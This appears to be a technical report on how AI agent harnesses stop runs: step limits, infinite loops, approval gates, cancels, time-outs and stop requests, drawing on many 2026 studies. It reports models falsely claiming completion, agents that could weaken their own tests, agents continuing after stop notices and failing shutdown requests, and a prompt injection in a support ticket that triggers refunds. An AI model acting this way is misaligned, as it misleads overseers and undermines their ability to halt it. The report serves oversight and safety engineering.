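Most runs end before anyone tries to stop them. Either the model's reply ends the loop, usually because it contains no tool call, or the run reaches the harness's limit on steps, time, tokens, money, retries or levels of subagents. A reply that ends the loop is supposed to mean that the task is finished, but a run that reaches a limit may end with the task unfinished.

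### When a reply ends the loop

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 widely used frameworks for building agents determine whether a run continues. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates. Three use ordinary code that checks stored data or a counter. The documentation for the last one, CrewAI, gives a step limit but no rule for a normal ending. The researchers picked well-known frameworks rather than a random sample, so the counts don't show how common each method is among agents in use.

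| What ends the loop | Where the signal comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | the model | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain |
| A fixed phrase in the reply | the model | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A call to a special "finish" tool | the model | smolagents, Google ADK, Auto-GPT |
| An event or condition in the program | the harness | LlamaIndex, Dify |
| A count of rounds | the harness | Semantic Kernel |

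The OpenAI and Anthropic kits end the run when the model replies without a tool call. This is simple, but it ends the run both when the model has finished and when it has written "Next I'll run the tests" without requesting the command that runs them. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, records both cases as "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task, although it has a separate status for stuck agents.

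Wang, Wang and Wu tested the rule on short office jobs with two actions each, such as moving a meeting and then telling the participants. Of 576 runs with eight models, 53.8% succeeded and 45.5% stalled because the model wrote to the user when it should have acted, and the simulated user had nothing to add. In another version, the harness checked whether both actions had happened. If they had not, it told the model to continue and use default values for anything missing, which raised the success rate to 81.1%. Without permission to use defaults, the rate was 40.8%, so checking the task's state did not help by itself.

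### How accurately models report their progress

The main experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* used τ²-bench, a test in which agents help simulated customers of a phone company. The researchers told each model to end every message with one of four tags, indicating that it needed information, was ready to act, was partway through the task, or had completed it. They compared each tag with the state of the simulated system. Four of the eleven models that ran the full test hardly ever included the tag. The others almost always did, but the accuracy of their tags depended heavily on the stage of the task.

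| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

(For the last two models, the researchers first removed extra formatting that hid the tags.) In the models that did worst partway through, most of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already left, and 10–18% marked the task as completed too early. After completion, GPT-6 Astra's wrong tags all marked the finished task as unfinished. Most of these came when the agent had handed the customer over to a human or the customer had not yet confirmed the fix, so the tags may have reflected a stricter definition of "completed".

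A premature stop signal can end the loop, although a wrong tag did not in this experiment. In one run of the same benchmark, a model called the `done` tool when the customer's connection had reached only 27.5 of the required 200 megabits per second.

The reports also changed without any change in the task's progress. In a separate experiment with nine models, the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do, but a harness that reads "completed" would end the run either way.

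A harness can keep a run going until there is evidence that the task is done. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested this with simulated tools and found fewer premature endings than with a simpler check. Requiring evidence added an average of 0.9 steps and 4,653 tokens per run, which cost about a quarter of a cent. None of the 66 runs that were already complete continued unnecessarily.

### Limits in the harness

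A model that keeps requesting tools never signals that it has finished, so most frameworks also offer a step limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both call theirs `max_turns`, using "turn" for a single step. When a run reaches the limit, OpenAI's kit ends it with an error. LiveKit, a toolkit for voice agents, instead forbids further tool calls, so that the model has to answer the user and the conversation doesn't go silent.

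The default limit is 5 rounds in Semantic Kernel, 10 in the home-automation program Home Assistant, 20 in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 in OpenHands. No single number suits every agent, because repairing a large program takes many more steps than switching off the lights.

A step limit does not restrict how long a step takes or what it costs. One step can run a test suite for an hour or send 100,000 tokens to the model. A time limit restricts the duration, although it may not stop or undo what a tool has already started. A limit on tokens or money restricts the cost, but the harness can calculate the exact price of a call only after the reply arrives. It can therefore exceed the limit by one call, or by several if sub-agents are working at once, unless it reserves the highest possible price before each call.

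### Loops without an effective limit

These limits don't help if a programmer leaves them out or puts them in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for "infinite agentic loops", which they define as paths through a program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. A stopping condition that depends on the model's output does not count as effective, because the model might never produce that output. "Infinite" therefore means that the code does not guarantee an end. A run might still finish normally, or stop when the account runs out of money.

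Bisheng, an open-source platform for AI applications, includes, for example, an ordinary agent loop with no limit on rounds or time. The loop calls the model again whenever the last reply requested a tool, and each web search adds messages to the transcript.

Hou and colleagues wrote a program that finds such cases by reading an agent's code without running it. It translates the code into a common description that covers eight frameworks, because the same loop can look different in each. It then draws a graph connecting the loops, model calls, tool calls and growing lists in the code, and looks for cycles, which are paths that lead back to their start. The program reports a cycle if the agent can reach it, repeating it costs money or makes the stored data grow, and no limit covers the whole cycle. GPT-5.5 then filters out doubtful cases.

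The researchers ran it on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Code analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 reduced to 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the loop had a limit that the program missed. In one of them, the limit was the framework's default of three rounds.

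LangGraph accounted for 23 of the failures and AutoGen for 22, and the other 23 were spread over the remaining six frameworks. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was retrying after an error without counting the attempts. Another 16 were tool-call loops like Bisheng's, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on their length. A virtual assistant that Nvidia publishes as a template has a loop of this sort. Whenever the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of calls.

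The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven more failures when they checked alerts from two other methods, in which Codex or GPT-5.5 read the code directly. Nobody knows how many failures all three methods missed. The filter's results also vary somewhat between runs, and two repeat runs covered only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

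Hou and colleagues judged from the code, without running the loops, that 65 of the 68 could run up API charges and tie up the model service. Nineteen could fill the context window, and five could use up the requests that an outside service allows. An attacker could trigger some of these loops, for instance with a document that makes a tool fail every time.

### Limits that multiply

Even when every loop has a limit, the total can be surprisingly large. Suppose a harness attempts a task up to three times, each attempt starts five sub-agents, and each sub-agent may take 20 steps. The limits allow

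3 × 5 × 20 = 300

model calls, without counting those of the main agent. If the setting means three retries after a failed first attempt, there can be four attempts and 400 calls. If each sub-agent may also start five of its own, there are 30 sub-agents per attempt, and the total for three attempts is 1,800.

If the input starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each step, as in the earlier example, a 20-step sub-agent sends a total of 290,000 input tokens before any discount for caching. Fifteen such sub-agents send 4.35 million. An operator who sees only "20 steps" in the settings would probably not expect a total that large.

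The solution is a budget that all the agents share. The harness might allow 100 calls for the whole task and subtract one for each call by any agent, including retries. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks pass budgets along this way by default. The counter has to be outside everything that can repeat, because a limit inside a retry resets on each attempt.

### Outer loops

Some harnesses treat the end of the agent's loop as one round of a larger loop. In its simplest form, the larger loop looks like this:

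```
repeat up to 10 times:
    run_agent("Make all the tests pass")
    if run_tests() succeeds:
        stop
```

Here `run_agent` runs a complete agent loop, which may take hundreds of steps. A "done" message from the model ends only the current round. The harness then runs the tests and starts the agent again if one fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar loop, which hands the problem to a person once the attempts run out.

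A well-known version is the Ralph loop, which *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) credits to Geoffrey Huntley. It runs an agent on the same written specification repeatedly until the agent succeeds. *BenchmarkAnything* uses the loop to turn existing programs into tests for computer chips, and counts a round as a success only if the program runs without crashing and passes two other automatic checks.

Each round of a Ralph loop starts with a new transcript, but the agent's earlier work survives in the project's code folder, or repo. *Loop Engineering* (2026) quotes Addy Osmani's summary, "the agent forgets, the repo doesn't." Starting afresh has an advantage over compaction because the model receives the original instructions in full every time.

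Coding agents now have outer loops built in. According to *LoopsBench* (2026), Claude Code's goal mode checks a condition after every turn, and Codex has a goal mode that keeps an objective in place throughout its loop. On the long tasks in *LoopsBench*, the best of four kinds of loop resolved only 24.11%, and the Ralph loop resolved 7.84%. A loop that stops only on success may well run indefinitely on the remaining tasks.

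*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends giving a loop several stopping conditions. In its example, an agent writes tests to cover all the code in a folder. The loop ends when a command confirms full coverage, when two rounds in a row bring no progress, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The check also has to be hard to cheat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* points out that a model cannot persuade a test runner to pass bad code, though it might persuade another model that judges its work. But an agent that can edit the tests can make them easier, so they need to be stored where its tools cannot write.

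A scheduler that starts the harness every hour also acts as an outer loop. Each run may end properly, but the series continues until somebody deletes the schedule. If the 300-call task above ran every hour, it could make 7,200 calls a day without exceeding any of its limits.

If an operator kills an agent in the middle of a round, an outer loop may treat this as a failed attempt and start another. The operator has to stop the outermost loop or delete the schedule first, and then end the run that is still going.

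### Stopping when more steps add little

A fixed limit applies regardless of how the task is going, so it can stop an agent one step before success or let it run for 400 steps on a hopeless attempt. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that further steps are not worth taking.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studied a loop in which one agent writes an answer and another criticises it. After each round, a small program turns the draft into a list of 384 numbers, e, that represents its meaning. The change between two drafts is

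dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

which is close to zero when they mean nearly the same thing. The loop stops after two consecutive changes below 0.06. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the changes were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so it stopped after the fourth draft. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

On 60 questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. However, stopping after the first draft used 86% fewer and had the highest average score of any practical rule. These were short factual questions for a small model, and revision may be more useful for longer work. Shrivastava also tried a version in which a model judged the quality of every draft. It stopped sooner but used 129% more tokens than six full rounds, because the judging used more tokens than stopping early saved.

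*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu et al., 2026) had more success using a model as the judge. After each round, the judge checks whether the answer covers everything the user asked for and whether the tool results support it. If information is missing, the agent continues. If the information is there but the answer is incomplete, the harness has the model write a complete answer. If the answer is complete and the tool calls and results have stopped changing, the loop ends. Without these checks, the average run on one benchmark grew from about 3.4 rounds to 7.43, and accuracy fell from 94% to 61%.

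Other methods try to recognise runs that are going to fail. In *BAGEN* (2026), the model predicts at each step whether it can still finish within its budget. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of failure in the model's internal values. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a separate model to predict the outcome from the steps so far, and stops the run when that model is confident of either success or failure.

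| Method | Saving | Loss or error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava, drafts stop changing | 38% of tokens | no detectable loss of quality |
| Zheng and colleagues, answer complete | up to 88% of token cost | not the most accurate method in every test |
| *BAGEN*, model predicts failure | 28–64% of tokens on failed runs | success rate falls by 1.6–4.2 percentage points |
| Ruan and colleagues, internal values | up to 60% of generated tokens | up to 10% of the runs that would have succeeded |
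| *Divergent Paths*, separate model | 16–20% of steps | wrong about 10–16% of the runs it stops |

The savings are not comparable because the studies used different tasks and baselines. The 88% is the largest reduction against any competing method, not an average. Ruan and colleagues' method lets the operator choose how many successes to risk. Limiting the loss to 5% reduces the largest saving to 45%. *StopLoss* (2026) proposes a fairer measure, the cost per task solved, which includes the price of monitoring and counts the successes lost by stopping too early.

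Someone running an open-weight model can read its internal values, but a provider's customers generally cannot. *AgentStop* (2026), designed for agents on people's own computers, uses simpler signs: the probabilities of the tokens the model generated, the length of each output, and how much of each step repeats the one before. The last sign would catch the repetition that plagued ReAct and Auto-GPT.

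These methods detect wasted effort but don't detect harm. An agent deleting the wrong customer's records may appear to be making quick, steady progress on its task, and it could finish well within its step limit.

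## What pause, reject, cancel and time-out controls do

A step limit or a budget ends a run regardless of what the agent is doing. To stop one particular action, such as a refund to the wrong customer, an operator needs finer controls. She can make the action wait for her decision and then reject it. She can also cancel the run, or set a time limit after which the software stops waiting for it to finish. These controls may do less than their names suggest, because one step can start several actions at once and some actions cannot be interrupted once started.

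### How a run waits for a decision

An approval gate sits between the model's tool call and the code that would carry it out. When the model requests a tool that needs approval, the harness stores the request, pauses the loop and shows the request to a person. If she approves it, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the transcript. If she rejects it, the harness adds a refusal, and the model can respond to that in the next step. (Whether she reads the request before she clicks is a separate matter.)

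LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, represents a task as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code. To get a person's approval, a node calls the function `interrupt`, which pauses the graph. LangGraph saves the state of the graph after each step, so the pause can last indefinitely, according to LangChain's *human in the loop*. To resume, the program calls the graph again with the person's answer, and `interrupt` returns that answer to the node.

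A server can pause a run without storing anything. In TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture*, which describes a toolkit for web applications, the run ends with the outcome "interrupt". The user's browser then sends back the full message history with the user's decision, and the server rebuilds the paused call from that history.

A harness also needs a rule for approval requests that are still open when somebody stops the agent. Without one, a person could press Stop, later click "Allow" in a window that was still open, and so run the action. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing personal AI assistants, ends the waiting call with an error, since the approval no longer matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes this case in a catalogue of 30 design decisions and proposes that no new tool or model request may start after a stop. Joshi also built a harness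 and judged that it failed this item.

### A refund and the e-mail about it

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent needs a manager's approval for refunds but not for e-mails. A customer complains about a broken lamp. In one reply, the model requests an £80 refund and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way.

| Time | Refund (needs approval) | E-mail (does not) |
|---|---|---|
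| 14:00:00 | the harness holds it | the harness starts sending it |
| 14:00:01 | waiting | the mail server accepts it |
| 14:20:00 | the manager rejects it | the customer has read it |

The gate held the refund, so no money moved. The e-mail was still sent because it had no gate and ran in parallel with the paused refund. The shop has now promised the customer a refund that its manager rejected. A faster decision by the manager would hardly have helped, because the e-mail was sent within a second.

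If the model had requested only the refund and left the e-mail for its next reply, it would have received the rejection before writing anything to the customer.

### Six frameworks tested

Khan (2026), an independent researcher, examined such cases in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026. He starts from four things an operator would expect of these controls:

1. An action that needs approval does not take effect before somebody decides.
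2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat an action that has already happened.
4. Nothing takes effect after a cancel or a time-out.

Khan tested these expectations on five frameworks in Python and one in JavaScript. For this part, he replaced the language model with small scripts that made the tool calls in a fixed order and recorded when each effect happened, so a failure could only come from the framework. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

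| Framework | An action beside the paused one runs | Resuming repeats an action | An action lands after a cancel | An action lands after a time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | with some tools | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | with some tools | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | with some tools | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | with some tools | no |
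| CrewAI | has no gate before actions | not tested | yes | yes, before the error appears |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of the count for paused actions. The other five all let a neighbouring action run during the pause. They represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Rejection failed wherever the pause failed, because the neighbouring action had already run by the time the person said no.

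Khan defends his standard with the example of an operator who requires approval before a refund, intending that no refund happens until she agrees. The gate in the shop's agent met that standard, but the run did not meet the wider expectation that pausing it holds back everything that matters. Khan argues that the names and documentation of these controls imply that it does, though he leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to say whether each behaviour is a bug or a design choice.

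### Which neighbouring actions escape

LangGraph runs workflows in rounds, running all the ready nodes in parallel and waiting for them to finish before it starts the next round. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight nodes, each with one approval gate and up to three actions with outside effects. Khan then ran them to see which actions the gate held back.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
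|---|---|
| Beside the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate, on its own path | 0 of 363 |

The pause keeps the next round from starting but doesn't interrupt the current one, so a developer can tell from the graph which actions a gate will hold. In a framework like OpenAI's, the equivalent of a round is the set of tool calls in one reply, and the model chooses that set each time.

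Khan tried five pause lengths from zero to two seconds, and the neighbouring action ran in all 20 attempts at each. He also had one workflow send a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

### How often models combine such actions

An action can escape in this way only if the model requests it in the same reply as a gated one. Khan wrote ten tasks that each offered the model two harmless lookup tools and one consequential tool that a real operator would put behind a gate. He ran each task 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model requested the consequential tool and a lookup in the same reply.

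He then used LangGraph to run the three tasks that had produced this combination most readily. One branch had an approval gate, and the consequential action ran on a parallel branch.

| Model | Risky combination over ten tasks | Highest rate on one task | Live runs in which the action ran during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% | 56 of 300 |
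| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% | not run |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, the action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 live runs, including every run in which the model produced the combination. Khan acknowledges that this follows almost automatically from the set-up. The action had the name of the tool that needed approval, but Khan had placed it alongside the approval gate, where the gate couldn't block it. The 215 runs therefore show how readily models combine actions on tasks chosen to encourage it, not that a gate failed to block an action it controlled. With GPT-4o, the results were similar on LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

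The rates also depend on how a model's calls are routed. Llama almost never produced the risky combination through the relay service OpenRouter, but did so in 8% of classifiable runs on another company's servers. When Khan removed the consequential tool, Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek still never requested two harmless lookups together through OpenRouter in 90 attempts, so their low rates there were not due to caution.

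On ordinary tasks, the danger was much rarer. Khan recorded 431 replies with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 of them, the model requested an action that would need approval, and none of these included a harmless lookup. Both models tended to look up several things at once and then act one step at a time. But GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 replies with actions needing approval, while Claude never did so.

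Whether a model requests several actions in one reply seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs with two independent parts, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both actions in the same reply in all 500 runs. The refund and its e-mail are a job of this kind. Tasks with more than one consequential action are not unusual either. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two.

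An attacker can also provoke the combination. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. Even if a model usually acts one step at a time, the harness doesn't enforce this, so an operator can't depend on it.

### When resuming repeats an action

When a paused LangGraph node resumes, it runs again from its first line, and this time `interrupt` returns the person's answer instead of pausing. If a node charges a customer's card and then pauses for a manager to approve the shipment, it will charge the card a second time when the manager approves.

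LangChain's *add human in the loop* documents this behaviour and advises developers to put an interrupt at the start of a node or in its own node, so that nothing consequential runs before it. In Khan's random workflows, where each action had its own node, the gate's code ran again on every resume, but each completed action happened only once.

Microsoft's framework, OpenAI's kit and LlamaIndex avoid the problem by saving the results of completed work with the paused run. When the run resumes, they use those results instead of repeating the actions.

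Saving also has to happen in the right order. Khan reported that LangGraph writes the record of a finished task and the next checkpoint at the same time, without ensuring that the record is saved first. If the program crashes at that moment, the task may run again on one machine but not on another. Several developers reproduced the duplicated effect, and contributors have proposed three fixes.

### How a cancel reaches a running tool

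Pressing Stop sets a signal in the harness. What happens next depends on when the tool checks for it, and some tools never do.

Many Python tools are written as asynchronous code, which hands back control whenever it has to wait, for example for a reply from a website. A cancel takes effect at the next such point. In Khan's tests, LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's kit all stopped asynchronous tools cleanly. But a programmer can write the same tool as ordinary blocking code, which the framework runs in a separate thread so that the rest of the program can continue. Python has no safe way to interrupt a thread from outside. When Khan tested blocking tools, the harness reported the run as cancelled, but the thread kept running and the tool's action still took effect.

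Cancelling is harder in JavaScript, where an operation that has started as a "promise" cannot be interrupted. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools still ran to completion after the cancel. So whether Stop works can depend on the programming language and on how the tool is written, and the person pressing the button can't see either.

In *enclawed*, the agent's code checks for a stop between actions, so pressing Stop doesn't shorten an action that is already under way.

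Even a successful cancel may come too late if other agents have already used the cancelled agent's output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar case in a smart-home service, where a planner gave an assistant a device schedule with a faulty entry. Once the assistant had read the schedule, blocking it at the source had no effect, and an average of 13 faulty lamp commands per run still went through. Stopping the planner's whole team prevented these commands but also shut down the assistant.

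When tools run on other machines, a cancel command has to reach those machines to stop them. Zhan and colleagues ran their agents across three sites, and the 99th-percentile time for a control command to reach the busiest site and be confirmed was 2.3 seconds. An action due before the command arrived would still go ahead.

### What a time-out leaves open

A time-out is a cancel triggered by a clock, and it has the same weakness. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a whole run, so Khan added one in the surrounding program, as a developer would have to. In both, the caller received a time-out error, but the action still took effect afterwards. CrewAI returned the error only after the late action had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway.

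If a developer puts a time limit on a tool that OpenAI's kit cannot interrupt, the kit raises an error when she sets the tool up. This is inconvenient, but it keeps developers from relying on a limit that wouldn't work.

If the request has gone to another company's server, the harness can't determine from a time-out whether the action happened. The request may have been lost on the way, it may still be travelling, or it may have succeeded while the confirmation was lost, as with the invoice e-mail whose sender was killed too early. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle this uncertainty in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, including billing and e-mail. The tasks instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once.

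If the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models looked up the action and created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs. If the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, so they sent it again and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Li proves that no amount of checking solves the second case. Suppose a request times out at time t₀ and never arrives. To complete the task, the agent must send it again at some point, say within a time T. Now suppose that the original request does arrive, but only after a delay δ, and that lookups run behind by λ. If

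δ > T + λ,

the agent has seen exactly the same thing in both cases by the time it resends. It therefore resends in both, and in the second case the action happens twice.

The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so resending is safe. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

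### Comparison with a workflow engine

Companies already use software that keeps long jobs running through crashes. Temporal, a well-known example, records the result of each completed activity in a journal. After a crash, it replays the journal and reuses the recorded results.

Khan ran his tests on Temporal as well. Resuming never repeated an action, even when he forced a complete replay. The other results were much like those of the agent frameworks. While one activity was paused, another in parallel with it still ran, and activities finished even after their time limits had passed. A cancelled activity stopped only if it regularly reported to the server that it was still running, because Temporal sends the cancellation in its reply to that report.

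Temporal's documentation describes cancellation and time-outs in these terms. It doesn't suggest that a waiting branch holds up other branches, so their continuing to run doesn't contradict it. But moving an agent to an engine like Temporal would solve only the problem of repeated actions.

Khan gives a general reason why the pause is hard to fix. If several actions can run at once and a gate stops only its own branch, a framework has three options. It can hold every consequential action in the round until somebody decides, which makes the agent slower, let the other actions run, or require a separate component to approve each action immediately before it takes effect. Anyone who writes a harness can already choose the first option. The agent that comes with τ-bench takes it to an extreme by keeping only the first tool call in each reply and discarding the rest.

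### Khan's external gate

Khan built a component of this sort, called SoundGate. It is a small program that runs separately from the agent. Before a tool does anything consequential, a wrapper of about 22 lines of Python sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key for the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies its checks in a fixed order:

```
if the run has been cancelled:          refuse
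if this action has already gone ahead:  refuse
if somebody has rejected it:            refuse
if it needs approval:                   hold it until somebody decides
otherwise:                              let it go ahead
```

The first check applies to tools still running after a cancel. Such a tool can keep computing, but SoundGate denies its request to send its e-mail. The second check works like an idempotency key and prevents repeated actions after a resume. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action ran during a pause.

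If the shop's operator had connected her agent to SoundGate but still required approval only for refunds, the e-mail would still have gone out. In Khan's repeat runs, the neighbouring action was marked as needing approval, whereas in the original runs it had no gate. Part of the improvement from 215 to zero therefore comes from adding the missing gate. The operator could add that gate in LangGraph too, by requiring approval for e-mails as well as refunds. LangChain documents how to answer several open requests at once by matching each answer to its request's identifier.

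SoundGate's advantage is greater for cancels, time-outs and repeats, where a framework's own gate doesn't help. Khan checked its decision logic unusually thoroughly for a project of this size, using mathematical proofs and 12 million random operations, and found two errors that his ordinary tests had missed. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, SoundGate approved all 20 legitimate actions and added about a millisecond to each. However, Khan designed both the remedy and the tests, and he is the only listed evaluator. Li's results independently support one part of the remedy by showing that keys prevent most duplicates.

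SoundGate works only if every consequential action passes through it. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool's actions bypass SoundGate. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block all of the tools' network connections except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with a visible error the first time someone uses it. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need a separate block.

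Zhan and colleagues use a similar design that depends on the same condition. Their gateway checks each action again as it takes effect, using a lock that a stop command also needs. The stop and the action therefore cannot overlap, so an action either completes before the stop or is checked against it at the gateway.

Neither design can undo an action that has already gone ahead. If the shop's manager approves the refund and cancels the run a second later, the bank may already be processing the payment, and she would then have to ask the bank to reverse it.

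### Reports from users and fixes so far

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of such failures: six of repeated actions, five of problems with parallel approvals, and two of runs that continued after a cancel. The five users with parallel approvals described answers reaching the wrong request or a node running again too early. None of them wrote that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding. The reports show that these faults occur outside Khan's tests, but not how often. Most of the reports come from LangGraph, which has the largest tracker.

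LangGraph's developers have fixed some of this. They merged a partial fix for single interrupts and fixed three faults in the routing of parallel approvals in January 2026. A maintainer had also reported that a node with two open requests runs again after only one is answered, and that issue was still open in July. None of these changes makes a neighbouring action wait. For now, an operator who wants the e-mail to wait for the refund has to put the e-mail behind a gate too, or have the harness run the two actions one after the other.

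## Asking the model to stop, compared with ending its loop

A user who sees an agent going wrong will often type "stop" into the chat. Unless the harness recognises the word as a command, it adds it to the transcript like any other message and sends it to the model with the next call. The model may reply that it has stopped, or it may reply with another tool call, which the harness then runs as usual.

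A stop message works only if the model runs at least once more and its reply contains no tool calls. In an enforced stop, the harness ends the loop itself, without waiting for a reply.

### A server check interrupted halfway

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared the two ways of stopping an agent. Each agent's routine job was to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and write a summary. Its only tool ran read-only commands, and the job took about four of them. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

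In half of the interrupted runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could place it. In the other half, it appeared as a message in the conversation.

| Where the notice appeared | Runs that stopped | Runs whose final message mentioned the notice | Further commands per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.5 |
| In the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | about 2.5 |

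The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the notice was in the conversation, the agents typically finished the check, wrote the summary and only then mentioned, sometimes apologetically, that they had been asked to stop. Munirathinam concedes that running two more harmless commands and then reporting the notice is different from defying it. But an agent that responded the same way while deleting files would delete more of them before it stopped.

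The result does not hold for every model. With the notice in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. Gemini completed the whole check in all ten runs without a notice, so it was not simply finishing early when it stopped.

Munirathinam also tested a login notice saying that automated agents were not welcome on the server. GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini in 11. Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well once a task is under way, which fits the results for GPT-4o mini but not for Gemini. With 20 runs per test, Gemini's difference between the two tests could be due to chance. Still, a model's response to one kind of request evidently does not reliably predict its response to the other.

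Munirathinam enforced the stop with harness code that searched every tool result for the notice's first line and ended the loop on finding it. On a simulated task with six models, this code stopped all 120 runs that contained the notice and none of the 60 that didn't. When the same models decided for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini accounted for 20 of those, while the other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20. In total, the agents carried out 195 actions after the notice.

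The 120 out of 120 result confirms that the code worked, but it is not evidence about the models, which had no part in the decision. Because the code reacts to text, anyone who can put the right line on a web page that the agent reads can also stop the agent. A stop button in the harness avoids this weakness if only the operator can press it.

### Stop requests to newer models

Most of these models, such as GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), are old by now. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of agents working on programming tasks, cut each off at a random point, added a request to stop and examined the model's reply. The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and had to terminate.

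The instructions told each model that it could stop, postpone stopping or refuse. It could also ask the harness to check a digital signature, which showed whether the request came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (a set of bug-fixing tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded sessions of real programmers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed to stop in no more than 0.3% of cases on any of the three.

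The tests differ too much to compare this result directly with 0 of 40, though it looks far better. Biyani and colleagues had told the models beforehand that stopping was an available action and who was entitled to request it, whereas Munirathinam's agents had no such preparation. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version in which the request was plain text, with no trusted operator or signature. In a third version, they hid a stop request in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. The right response was to ignore this request, because nobody in authority had sent it.

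| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped wrongly for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
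| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

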